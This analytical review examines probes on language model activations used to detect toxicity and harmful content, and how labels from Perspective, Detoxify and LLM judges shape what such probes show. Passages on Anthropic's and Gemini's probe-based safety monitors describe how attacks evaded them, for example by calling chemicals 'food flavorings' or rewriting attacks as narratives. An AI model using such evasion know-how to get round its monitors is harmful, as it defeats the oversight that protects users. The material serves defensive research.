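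The study's controls don't settle this. Waldis and colleagues trained 20 probes for each measurement, using four splits of the data and five random seeds. They also retrained the probes on randomly shuffled scores and report in the appendix that performance fell far below that on the real scores, which is good evidence that the probes were not just memorising labels. Another check, which measured how concisely the labels can be described using the activations, also pointed to the lower layers. But neither check compares the probes with a classifier that sees only the words, so a probe that only detected swear words would pass both, as it would pass Hewitt and Liang's control task.

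### Profanity and threats

The probes predicted some attributes better than others. General toxicity was among the most strongly encoded attributes, and threats were among the weakest. To explain the difference, Waldis and colleagues measured how much each attribute depends on single words:

word sensitivity = (highest score of any single word in the prompt) − (score of the whole prompt)

If a prompt scores 0.5 for profanity and its highest-scoring word scores 0.8 alone, its word sensitivity is 0.3. A negative value means the whole prompt scores higher than any of its words. The average was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content, and near zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats. Waldis and colleagues conclude that language models encode toxicity more strongly when it depends on individual words than when it depends on context.

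Both word sensitivity and the probe's target come from Perspective's scores. If the profanity score depends almost entirely on whether a swear word is present, word sensitivity will be high, and a probe will predict the score well just by detecting swear words. If the threat score depends on subtler combinations of words, word sensitivity will be low, and the score will be harder for a linear probe to predict. The pattern could therefore appear even in a language model that represented profanity and threats equally well.

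The threat labels may also be poorer. Threats were rare in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, so a classifier trained on similar data has few examples to learn from. The average threat score in the *Aligned Probing* prompts was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for profanity and 0.19 for general toxicity. With so few high scores, much of the variation may be noise among the low ones. The prompts are also sentence fragments, which can make them ambiguous. One of the paper's examples for the threat attribute begins "If you want to kill", which could lead to a threat or to advice on killing weeds.

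Perspective's threat scores were unstable as well. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores published with RealToxicityPrompts in 2020 with scores for the same prompts in 2023. Turning the old distribution into the new one would require moving threat scores by an average of 0.189, the most of any attribute, and profanity scores by 0.093. A probe trained to predict the 2020 threat scores would have learned something quite different from one trained to predict the 2023 scores.

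Some of the evidence points to the language models rather than to noisy labels. Sexually explicit content was most decodable in the lower layers, while identity attacks peaked later, around layer 7. Noisy labels would lower the correlation at every layer but wouldn't move the peak to a later one. One would expect a later peak if the models need several layers to combine words into the information that predicts an identity attack. Earlier research also found that language models encode properties of words more strongly than properties of context.

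Both Perspective and the models probably contribute to the difference between profanity and threats, but the data can't show how much each does. A word-count classifier for each attribute would help by showing how well vocabulary alone predicts each score. Human ratings of the same prompts and words would help more, because if the difference remained under those labels, it could not come from Perspective.

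### Whether encoding toxicity makes models less toxic

Waldis and colleagues also compared the probes' results with expected maximum toxicity (EMT), the highest score among a model's 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Less toxic models tended to encode more about the toxicity of the input. In the Forward scenario, the correlation between EMT and the strength of the encoding reached −0.89 for toxic prompts.

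That figure may depend heavily on a single difference between two groups of models. After toxic prompts, average EMT was 0.62 for models that were only pre-trained and 0.33 for instruction-tuned models, which were also trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models also encoded more information about input toxicity. Instruction tuning could have caused both differences without either one causing the other.

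The paper itself contains a counterexample, since two of its models became much less toxic without encoding more about toxicity. Detoxifying with DPO reduced Llama 2's EMT on toxic prompts from 0.63 to 0.33 and Llama 3's from 0.63 to 0.29, but the detoxified models encoded less about toxicity in all four scenarios. They also encoded less about unrelated properties such as input length, so DPO seems to have disturbed their activations more generally.

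To test for a causal link, Waldis and colleagues skipped layers 2 to 10 of the pre-trained OLMo model one at a time. Toxicity was especially decodable in these layers. Skipping a layer raised EMT by 2.0 on average and by 6.2 for layer 7. For profanity, the increase was as large as 16.0. These figures are presumably in hundredths, since EMT runs from 0 to 1. Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about input toxicity helps a model write less toxic text.

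The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. Skipping a layer removes everything the layer adds, including information about grammar and topic, so the damaged model may simply write worse text that Perspective happens to score higher. Skipping layers where toxicity is less decodable, or removing only the probe's direction, would have been a useful comparison. Lee and colleagues made a more targeted change by subtracting a probe's vector, and their result is better evidence that a model uses the information a toxicity probe detects.

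### Known errors in the labels

Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may be biased and may miss some forms of toxicity, and researchers have documented both problems. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data. Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels for accuracy, but a second audit found that most comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. A classifier trained on those comments can learn to treat the identity term itself as a sign of toxicity, even if every label is correct.

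Hartmann and colleagues collect many other examples. Perspective disproportionately flags African American English and reclaimed slurs. It misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge, and sometimes flags replies that argue against hate. Its errors also differ between languages. It scored an abusive word in Hindi at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. When researchers used it to detect political incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, its best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, partly because toxicity and incivility are different concepts.

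The cause of the dialect errors remains unknown, and Jigsaw has not published enough about its raters for outsiders to determine it. The errors could have come from the raters, since Sap and colleagues found that some raters judged posts in African American English more harshly than other raters did. They could also have come from the rating instructions or the choice of comments.

When Perspective also supplies the test labels, a probe gains accuracy by copying these errors, as it would with labels from a biased panel of raters. The same errors can affect the language model being probed, because some developers have used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data. This filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ+ content, so the model is trained on fewer examples of how those communities use language.

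### Labels that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and the same text could then receive a different score. Jigsaw ran an online group for announcements but said it could not notify users of every update. Users had no way to request an older version.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. These counts give a 46% reduction, though the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, while only 232 changed the other way. The dataset originally had 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring only 5,228 remained in the top quarter.

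A probe that reproduced every one of the 2020 labels would still be about 90% accurate on the 2023 labels, because most prompts were labelled non-toxic in both years. But only a little over half of the prompts it flagged would still count as toxic, even though the probe, the language model and the texts had not changed.

Rankings of language models shifted too. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares models on many tests, had Perspective toxicity results for 37 of them. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' saved outputs in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

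Researchers also run into problems when they combine old scores for prompts with new scores for continuations, because the two sets reflect different standards. *Aligned Probing* probably avoided the worst of this, because its prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.19. That matches the average Pozzobon and colleagues found when they rescored the dataset, rather than the published average of 0.29.

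### The closure of Perspective

Perspective is due to close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites changes in AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool, and says it will not directly help users move to another service. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026, so only existing users can still score texts.

After the closure, researchers can still train probes on texts whose scores someone has saved, but they can't get Perspective labels for anything new. They could therefore replicate only part of *Aligned Probing* on a new language model. The Input and Forward scenarios need scores only for the prompts, which already exist. The Output and Backward scenarios and the layer-skipping test need scores for whatever the new model writes.

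Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective, and they have released the scores for 5,897,618 texts. The release gives other researchers a fixed set of labels that updates to Perspective can't change. It covers RealToxicityPrompts and 21,969 items from *Aligned Probing*. It also includes almost two million texts from Civil Comments and about 159,000 Wikipedia comments, both with human ratings, so researchers can compare Perspective with people on the same texts. However, Perspective's training data included Wikipedia comments, so its agreement with raters may be higher on these collections than on new text.

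The release contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. It also has no scores for sexually explicit content, one of the six attributes in *Aligned Probing*. All the scores date from 2026, so researchers can't use them to reproduce labels from earlier versions or to determine which version an older paper used.

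Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the scores only for historical comparison, and using human labels for new work where possible. Someone could use the nearly six million examples to train a classifier that imitates Perspective, then label new text with it. Those labels would be two steps removed from human labels and would contain the imitator's mistakes as well as Perspective's.

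## Labels from language models used as judges

Perspective and Detoxify can supply labels only for the kinds of content their human raters judged. A developer who wants to detect help with chemical weapons would have to collect new ratings and train a new classifier. A large language model can instead apply a written definition of whatever the developer wants to detect, so the developer can change the labels just by changing the instructions.

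Researchers use this ability in two ways. They can ask a model to write examples of a specified kind and use the specification as the label, so anything it writes when asked for a harmful request is labelled "harmful". They can also have it grade existing texts against a written policy.

### Writing examples and grading them

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates labelled examples from a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying controlled chemicals. A model that has not been trained to refuse writes queries for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model removes accidental refusals, since any among the harmful answers would be mislabelled. The team also translates, paraphrases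 and disguises the texts, keeping the original labels. Sharma and colleagues used the data to fine-tune language models as classifiers, but note that it could also train linear probes.

With this method, a label is wrong when the text doesn't match the instruction. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 50,050 plainly worded harmful prompts across 13 risk categories for the WildJailbreak dataset. One of their examples asks for a diagnosis of the user's symptoms and whether they amount to a psychotic disorder, which many people would consider a reasonable question. The team used a classifier to remove harmless prompts, but that classifier was trained mostly on GPT-4's own judgements. GPT-4 had judged each of the classifier's training prompts four times under different instructions, and the team kept only the prompts on which all four judgements agreed.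 This removes inconsistent labels, but it can't catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time, and it discards many borderline cases.

Even when every label is correct, a probe can also learn differences in style between harmful and benign examples written by a model. A model that receives one instruction for harmful prompts and another for benign ones may write the two sets slightly differently. Jiang and colleagues dealt with the most obvious version of this problem by having GPT-4 write benign prompts that, like those in XSTest, contain alarming words. Less obvious differences in length or phrasing could remain.

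Grading avoids this problem when the texts come from somewhere else, and most errors then come from how the judge reads them. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) had three models rate historical texts for violence and four kinds of prejudice. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to rate higher than people did, GPT-3.5 tended to rate lower, and Llama 3.1 agreed with people best. The study had only 15 human-rated passages and the models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the kinds of error. All three models were very sensitive to any description of violence, and a probe can easily learn an error that consistent. Refusals probably also leave gaps among the worst texts, where labels matter most.

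### One label for a whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the linear probes in Anthropic's newer system on exchanges, each consisting of a user's input and the model's response. The response alone can be misleading. Attackers had evaded an earlier classifier by getting the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the prompt.

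Each exchange has a single label, 1 if it contains harmful content that the model should have refused to produce and 0 otherwise. But the probe gives a score at every token, so that the system can stop a response partway through. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If the score at every token were trained to match its exchange's label, the paragraph would count as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The best prediction for this harmless paragraph would then be a 0.5 probability of harm.

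Cunningham and colleagues changed the training loss to avoid this. They first average the probe's raw scores, w·h + b, over the latest 16 tokens, so that one stray high score has little effect. Call the average at token t z(t). Each position then gets a weight that grows with its score:

weight(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / Σₛ e^(z(s)/τ)

loss = Σₜ weight(t) × CE(y, σ(z(t)))

Here y is the exchange's label and CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the team set it to 1.

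Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 positions where z is −3 and 10 where z is 2. The ten high-scoring positions count for about 94% of the loss with these weights, compared with 10% if all positions were weighted equally, so scoring the opening as harmless adds little to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the positions the probe scores highest. This penalises false alarms heavily, which suits a system in which one false alarm cuts off the answer.

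The label doesn't identify which tokens are harmful. A probe could achieve a low loss by giving high scores to the wording of a jailbreak, before the model has written anything dangerous. A peak in the probe's score is therefore weak evidence that the harm occurs at that point.

### How well Anthropic's probes work

The experimental probe read activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Its training texts came from the synthetic pipeline, but its labels were probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues found similar performance with the pipeline's original yes-or-no labels. This is close to a direct comparison, on the same texts, of labels a model assigns by grading a text and labels set when the text is written, and the choice seems to have made little difference. However, the classifier had probably learned from the same kind of synthetic data,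 so the two sets of labels weren't independent.

The team tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who try to break a system's safeguards), none of whom had contributed to the training data. Language models also supplied the test labels, but by a different method. For each target question, they wrote a rubric based on an unguarded model's answer, then checked how many of the rubric's points a response covered. Extra filters removed refusals. These labels depend on how much useful detail a response contains, which is closer to actual harm than whether it falls into a restricted category.

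The team set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. At that threshold, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned language models and almost as well as the larger, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more benign scientific requests. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The team chose the weights for this average on the test set, which would normally be a concern, but equal weights did almost as well.

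In the production version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. Whether the response is blocked then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. That is the lowest rate of any system in the paper, but one success is too few for a firm ranking. An earlier two-stage system without probes would have had fewer than two such vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, based on its own rate.

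### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used several sources of labels for their cyber-misuse probes, which read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity experts labelled short attacks and benign security questions. Samples of ordinary traffic were labelled "benign" based on the dataset they came from. Many of the other test prompts are altered versions of existing ones and keep the original label. The paper lists 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 multi-turn attacks.

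The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect misuse, with the probe the team selected for further experiments. Errors are false alarms on benign prompts and missed attacks.

| Test prompts | Source of the label | Probe error | Flash error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Where they came from | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | Original request | 1.23% | 0.7% |
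| Benign security questions | Experts | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Benign multi-turn conversations | Written to specification | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks | Experts | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Original attack | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Written to specification | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks added | Original attack | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | Original attack, plus a model's check | 42.46% | 20.65% |

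The probe made fewer than half as many errors as Flash on the benign security questions, which experts had labelled. If Flash's verdicts had been the test labels, the probe could not have outperformed it. Flash did much better than the probe on multi-turn attacks and on attacks rewritten as narratives, both of which were rare or absent in the probe's training data.

When a prompt is altered, its original label stays correct only if the alteration preserves the harm. Kramár and colleagues recognise that turning an attack into a narrative could make it harmless, so they used a language model to check that the response was still harmful. They suspect that labelling mistakes account for some of the errors in their results.

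Some of the largest differences came from the probe's design rather than its labels. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts, presumably because a short attack hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe, a small neural network that scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score, missed 3.03%.

Overall, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 6.18% for the averaging linear probe. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe can have a low error and still miss many attacks. Using Flash to classify the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

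### Three datasets and a large gap

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained probes on the final-layer activation of the last token in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. The difference could mean that labels from language models are easier to predict than labels from people, but these scores alone don't establish this.

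The sources of the labels partly fit that reading. For WildJailbreak, Khatri and colleagues used only the plainly worded prompts, all of which GPT-4 had written to specification. BeaverTails has human labels. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them (*Beyond the Safety Bundle*, 2024). AEGIS 2.0 contains 26,000 interactions between people and language models, labeled for 12 kinds of hazard, but Khatri and colleagues don't say who assigned the labels, so its score can't support either side of the comparison.

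The gap between WildJailbreak and BeaverTails has several other possible causes. GPT-4 wrote both the training and the test prompts in WildJailbreak, so any consistent difference in how it wrote harmful and benign prompts would appear in both sets and help the probe. The paper doesn't include a text-only classifier for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 99.1% comes from wording.

The labels also apply to different things, prompts in WildJailbreak and responses in BeaverTails. The larger version of BeaverTails has 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts, or about six answers per prompt. In their method section, Khatri and colleagues describe feeding prompts to the model. If the probe never received the answers, it could not distinguish safe from unsafe answers to the same question, which would have lowered its score regardless of who supplied the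 labels.

Disagreement between raters would lower the BeaverTails score too. Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement on the safety label. If that is how often two raters agreed, no classifier could match a single rater's labels more than about 90% of the time.

A similar problem affects a comparison in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026), which tested probes on Llama-3.2-3B using human-labelled prompts from ToxicChat. The best type of probe reached an F1 of 84.5% when trained on other ToxicChat prompts, but only 72.9% when trained on WildGuardMix, which is partly synthetic. Both scores use the same test labels, which is better than comparing scores from different test sets. But the training texts differed as well as their labels, so either could explain the drop.

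To isolate the effect of the labeller, researchers would need to keep the texts, the model and the type of probe fixed. They could have people label a sample of WildJailbreak prompts and have a language model grade the BeaverTails pairs, then train probes on each set of labels. If the GPT-4-written prompts in WildJailbreak were still much easier for probes to classify under human labels, the texts would explain most of the gap.

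### Monitoring a model and understanding it

Khatri and colleagues ask whether a model can already recognize harmful content, and conclude that its activations contain safety information in linearly separable form. Their experiments don't establish that the information is linearly separable, because their probe is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, which can classify correctly even when no linear boundary separates the two classes. Such a probe can also learn distinctions that the model doesn't make, as Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe did.

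Those objections matter much less to a company that wants to screen traffic. Suppose the company already trusts an expensive judge but can't afford to run it on every exchange. If a probe sends only 5.5% of exchanges to the judge, the company spends about 94% less than it would by judging them all, since the probe itself adds almost nothing to the bill. The judge can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the exchanges that the probe lets through. The probe therefore needs to miss very few attacks, even if that means flagging many harmless exchanges.

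A probe can meet those requirements without detecting harmfulness itself. If attackers nearly always use recognisable jailbreak wording, a probe that detects the wording will send their requests to the judge, as the company intended. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from the same scores that the model has a concept of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. They suggest that the probe uses complementary signals, which would explain why combining it with a classifier works well. But those signals needn't be a concept of harm. The two fine-tuned classifiers are both separate language models, so one would expect them to make similar mistakes, and a very different kind of classifier could add useful information by relying on different shortcuts.

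The probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives, which suggests that shortcuts become a practical problem when attackers change their methods. A company can find such failures by regularly testing its monitor on new attacks and recent traffic, and can fix many of them by adding examples or sending more exchanges to the judge. Neither step requires knowing which concept, if any, the probe has found.

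## What a probe can show when a classifier supplied its labels

When a classifier supplies both the training labels and the test labels, a probe's score measures only how well the probe agrees with the classifier. A company that wants a cheaper substitute for the classifier can treat that agreement as success, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether a language model represents toxicity, because a probe may agree with a toxicity classifier without being right about toxicity.

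### Why no probe can outscore its labeller

When the same classifier labels both the training texts and the test texts, as Perspective did in *Aligned Probing*, a probe's score measures how often it agrees with that classifier. The classifier would score 100% on its own labels, so no probe can beat it, and a probe can match it only by repeating all of its answers, including the wrong ones. If the classifier flags "I am a gay man" as toxic and the probe doesn't, the probe is right but loses a point. It also loses a point if it catches a veiled threat that the classifier missed.

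T labels texts without using the language model's activations. A high score on new texts therefore still shows that the activations preserve the features of the text that T relies on, or other features that nearly always accompany them. The score doesn't show which features these are. If T relies mostly on swear words, the probe may need only those to match T's labels. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels would help to check this.

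### From agreement to accuracy

A probe's agreement with the classifier T limits how accurate the probe can be, and the limits are easy to calculate for yes-or-no labels. Assume each text has a correct answer, such as the verdict of a very large panel of raters. Let δ be the share of texts that T mislabels, and ε the share on which the probe disagrees with T. Because there are only two possible answers, the probe is right whenever it disagrees with T on a text that T mislabels. Let c be the share of all texts on which this happens.

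The probe repeats T's mistakes on a share δ − c of the texts, and it rejects T's correct answers on a share ε − c. Adding the two gives:

true error = δ + ε − 2c

The share of corrections can't be below zero or above either δ or ε, so:

|δ − ε| ≤ true error ≤ min(1, δ + ε)

Suppose the classifier T is wrong on 100 of 1,000 texts (δ = 10%) and the probe disagrees with T on 50 of the 1,000 (ε = 5%). If all 50 disagreements correct T's errors, the probe makes 50 errors and is 95% accurate. If all 50 are on texts that T got right, the probe makes 150 errors and is 85% accurate. A probe that agrees with T on 95% of texts can therefore have any accuracy from 85% to 95%, so it may be more or less accurate than T, which is 90% accurate.

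The probe is more accurate than T only if more than half of its disagreements with T are corrections. That is hard because T mislabels only a tenth of the texts. If the 50 disagreements fell on texts at random, about 5 would be corrections and 45 would be new errors, leaving the probe 86% accurate.

The table shows how the range changes with agreement when T is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 texts.

| Agreement with T | T's mistakes that the probe must repeat | Possible true accuracy |
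|---|---|---|
| 100% | All 100 | 90% |
| 99% | At least 90 | 89% to 91% |
| 95% | At least 50 | 85% to 95% |
| 90% | None | 80% to 100% |
| 80% | None | 70% to 90% |

If a probe agrees with T on 99% of examples, its accuracy on those examples is within one percentage point of T's. A probe could be far more accurate than T only if it disagreed with T fairly often, and it could then also be far less accurate. To work out even the range of accuracies the probe could have, the researcher has to know δ, which requires labels from another source.

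Continuous scores leave the probe's agreement with the truth just as uncertain. If T's scores have a correlation of r with the truth and the probe's scores have a correlation of s with T's, the probe's correlation with the truth lies within √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) of rs. In *Aligned Probing*, the highest average correlation between the probes' scores and Perspective's was 0.83. If Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.8 (a made-up figure) with human ratings of the same prompts, the probe's correlation with those ratings could be anywhere from 0.33 to almost 1.

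### When a probe outperforms its labeller

A probe trained on a classifier's labels can be more accurate than that classifier, although the probe gets its best possible score against T by reproducing those labels.

The simplest exception is a labeller that makes random mistakes. Suppose T mislabels a random 10% of texts. Nothing in a text predicts whether T mislabelled it, so a probe can't learn the mistakes if it has too many training examples to memorise. Among similar texts, nine in ten labels are correct, so the probe matches T most often by giving the most common label. An ideal probe would therefore be 100% accurate but agree with T only 90% of the time.

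A given version of a toxicity classifier always gives the same text the same score, so its mistakes aren't random. Whether a probe copies them depends on whether it can predict them from the activations. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with linear probes on a language model's activations for a set of science questions. They trained one probe, the labeller, on only part of each activation vector, and a second, the student, on the whole vector using the labeller's labels. The student could therefore copy the labeller exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. It barely improved on the labeller, and it agreed with the labeller much more often than the labeller was right, so it must have copied many of the mistakes.

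The team then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Finally, the team added random flips to the labels from one of the original labellers. The student trained on them was about as accurate as those labels had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random mistakes but learned the predictable ones.

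Real classifiers fall between these extremes. In the clearest example for probes, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 photographs. They trained linear probes on those labels using activations from DINO, a family of image models trained without category labels, and tested the probes on the true categories of 10,000 other photographs. AlexNet was right on 56.6%. The probes scored 60.7% on one DINO model and 64.2% on a stronger one. Probes trained on the true labels scored 63.7% and 74.9%. Both probes trained on AlexNet's labels were more accurate than AlexNet, presumably because DINO's activations group similar images together and some of AlexNet's mistakes cancel out within a group.

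*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* mostly studies language models and trains all of the student's weights. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically closed about half the gap between its labeller's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with true labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, since a student may already have learned things that its labeller hasn't.

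The students' agreement with the labeller was also often noticeably higher than the labeller's accuracy, which is possible only if they copied some of its mistakes. When the team added the labeller's verdict to each prompt, the students closed only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the verdict. In experiments with AlexNet as the labeller, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that students closed much of the gap when the labeller already performed nearly as well as they could with true labels, and less of it when the labeller was far behind.

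### Errors a probe would probably copy

The best-documented mistakes in toxicity labels are predictable from the wording. Early versions of Perspective, for example, tended to flag comments that contained identity terms. Using 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) documents a similar problem with "you" and related words in labels from language models. Among comments that most raters had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without any such words and 51% of those with at least four. The corresponding rates for a single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, were 6% and 10%.

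A language model's activations almost certainly encode whether a text contains "you". A probe trained on Haiku's labels would therefore probably learn the same mistake, and this would raise its score on a test set that Haiku also labeled.

Overall agreement with people can hide an error like this. Replies deep in a discussion address someone more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the human labels showed a fall of 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance made seven language models flag as many comments as the raters had, the two models that agreed best with the raters distorted this trend the most. Choosing a labeller for its overall agreement with people could therefore lead to the wrong trend, and to a probe that reproduces it.

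### When theory guarantees an improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student must do at least as well as its teacher under certain conditions. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of scores, and call the student's remaining difference from its teacher the misfit. Their main result is:

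student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − misfit

A gap between the student's scores and the teacher's therefore measures how much the student improves on the teacher. This corresponds to the best case for yes-or-no labels, where every disagreement corrects a mistake by the teacher.

A linear probe trained to minimise squared error learns the linear function of the activations that comes closest to the teacher's scores. Those scores are the truth plus the teacher's mistakes. If the truth is itself a linear function of the activations, the probe can reproduce it. The probe also reproduces whatever part of the mistakes is linear in the activations and drops the rest, which is the misfit. This matches the experiments, in which students kept the predictable errors and lost the random ones.

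The theorem requires toxicity to be a linear function of the activations. A probing study is often trying to find out whether this is true, so the researcher can't assume it to show that the probe has improved on its labeller. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version in which the truth is only approximately linear and the training data are limited, but it adds error terms that may be larger than the gain. Their result is also for squared error, while most probes that give yes-or-no answers use logistic regression.

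Human ratings can show that the theorem's conditions don't all hold. If they do hold, the probe's misfit can't be larger than the classifier's true error, because true error can't be negative. So if human ratings show that the classifier's error is smaller than the misfit, at least one condition has failed.

### Why the evidence must come from other labels

Two probes could each disagree with T on 50 of the 1,000 texts. If one corrects 50 of T's mistakes and the other adds 50 to them, the first is 95% accurate and the second is 85% accurate. Both still agree with T on 95% of the texts, and testing on more texts labelled by T would only give a more precise estimate of that agreement. Independent labels are needed to tell the probes apart, and the most useful texts to label are those on which a probe and T disagree.

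The labels used to check a probe also have to be independent in substance of the labels used to train it. Detoxify would be a poor check on a probe trained with Perspective's scores, because Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's labels and Jigsaw developed Perspective.

T's labels can also cause problems before the final test. Burns and colleagues found that their students often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the labeller's mistakes. On the language tasks, using true labels to decide when to stop training closed 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the labeller's labels. A researcher who uses T's labels to choose a probe's layer or settings similarly risks choosing the version that copies T best.

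### A classifier used at every stage

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether a probe could serve as a training signal for a language model and still detect toxicity afterwards. They used Detoxify to label the probes' training data, to train the model they compared the probes with, and to measure the results.

They used Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training, and asked it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments. For each response, they averaged the activations over the tokens the model wrote. Detoxify scored the text, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 500 responses. They used layer 20, which had the highest AUC on Detoxify's labels.

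They then generated five responses to each of 10,000 prompts and used DPO to make the least toxic of the five more likely and the most toxic less likely. They ranked the responses with Detoxify in one version, a single probe in another, and the average score of ten probes in the last. They then used Detoxify to count the toxic responses to 100 new prompts. To see whether toxicity was still decodable, they tested "held-out" probes, which had played no part in the training, and "retrained" probes, which were trained afterwards on the new model.

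| Source of the rankings | Toxic responses per 100 | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23 | – | – |
| Detoxify | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The toxicity measure favours the model trained on Detoxify's rankings, because that training lowered Detoxify's scores directly, while the probes could only pass on what they had learned from those scores. If Detoxify misses some kind of insult, its rankings can steer the model towards that insult and measured toxicity will still fall. Any of Detoxify's mistakes that a probe corrected would have counted against the probe. The result therefore can't show that Detoxify's rankings reduced toxicity more than the probes' did. Wehner and Fritz didn't expect the probes to do better, since toxicity is easy to detect in text, and they present the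 experiment as a proof of concept.

The differences are also too small to interpret. With 100 responses per model, chance could shift the difference between two models by roughly 9 percentage points in either direction. Detoxify and the probes differ by only 3 or 4 points, and even the fall from 23 to 14 is borderline. The team ran each version with a single random seed and warns that the results are noisy.

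They also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments while penalising activations that the probes scored as toxic. The toxicity rate rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. Elsewhere the paper gives 40% for training without the penalty, so the three-point difference could easily be noise.

The probes had higher AUCs on the models trained with probes than on the one trained with Detoxify, although one might expect a model trained against probes to learn to evade them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO rewards the model for keeping the features that separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Alternatively, the few toxic responses left after training with Detoxify may have had scores near the threshold, which would make them hard for any probe to rank. Oddly, retraining probes on the model trained with Detoxify gave a lower AUC than the held-out probes had,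 perhaps because there were too few toxic examples to train on.

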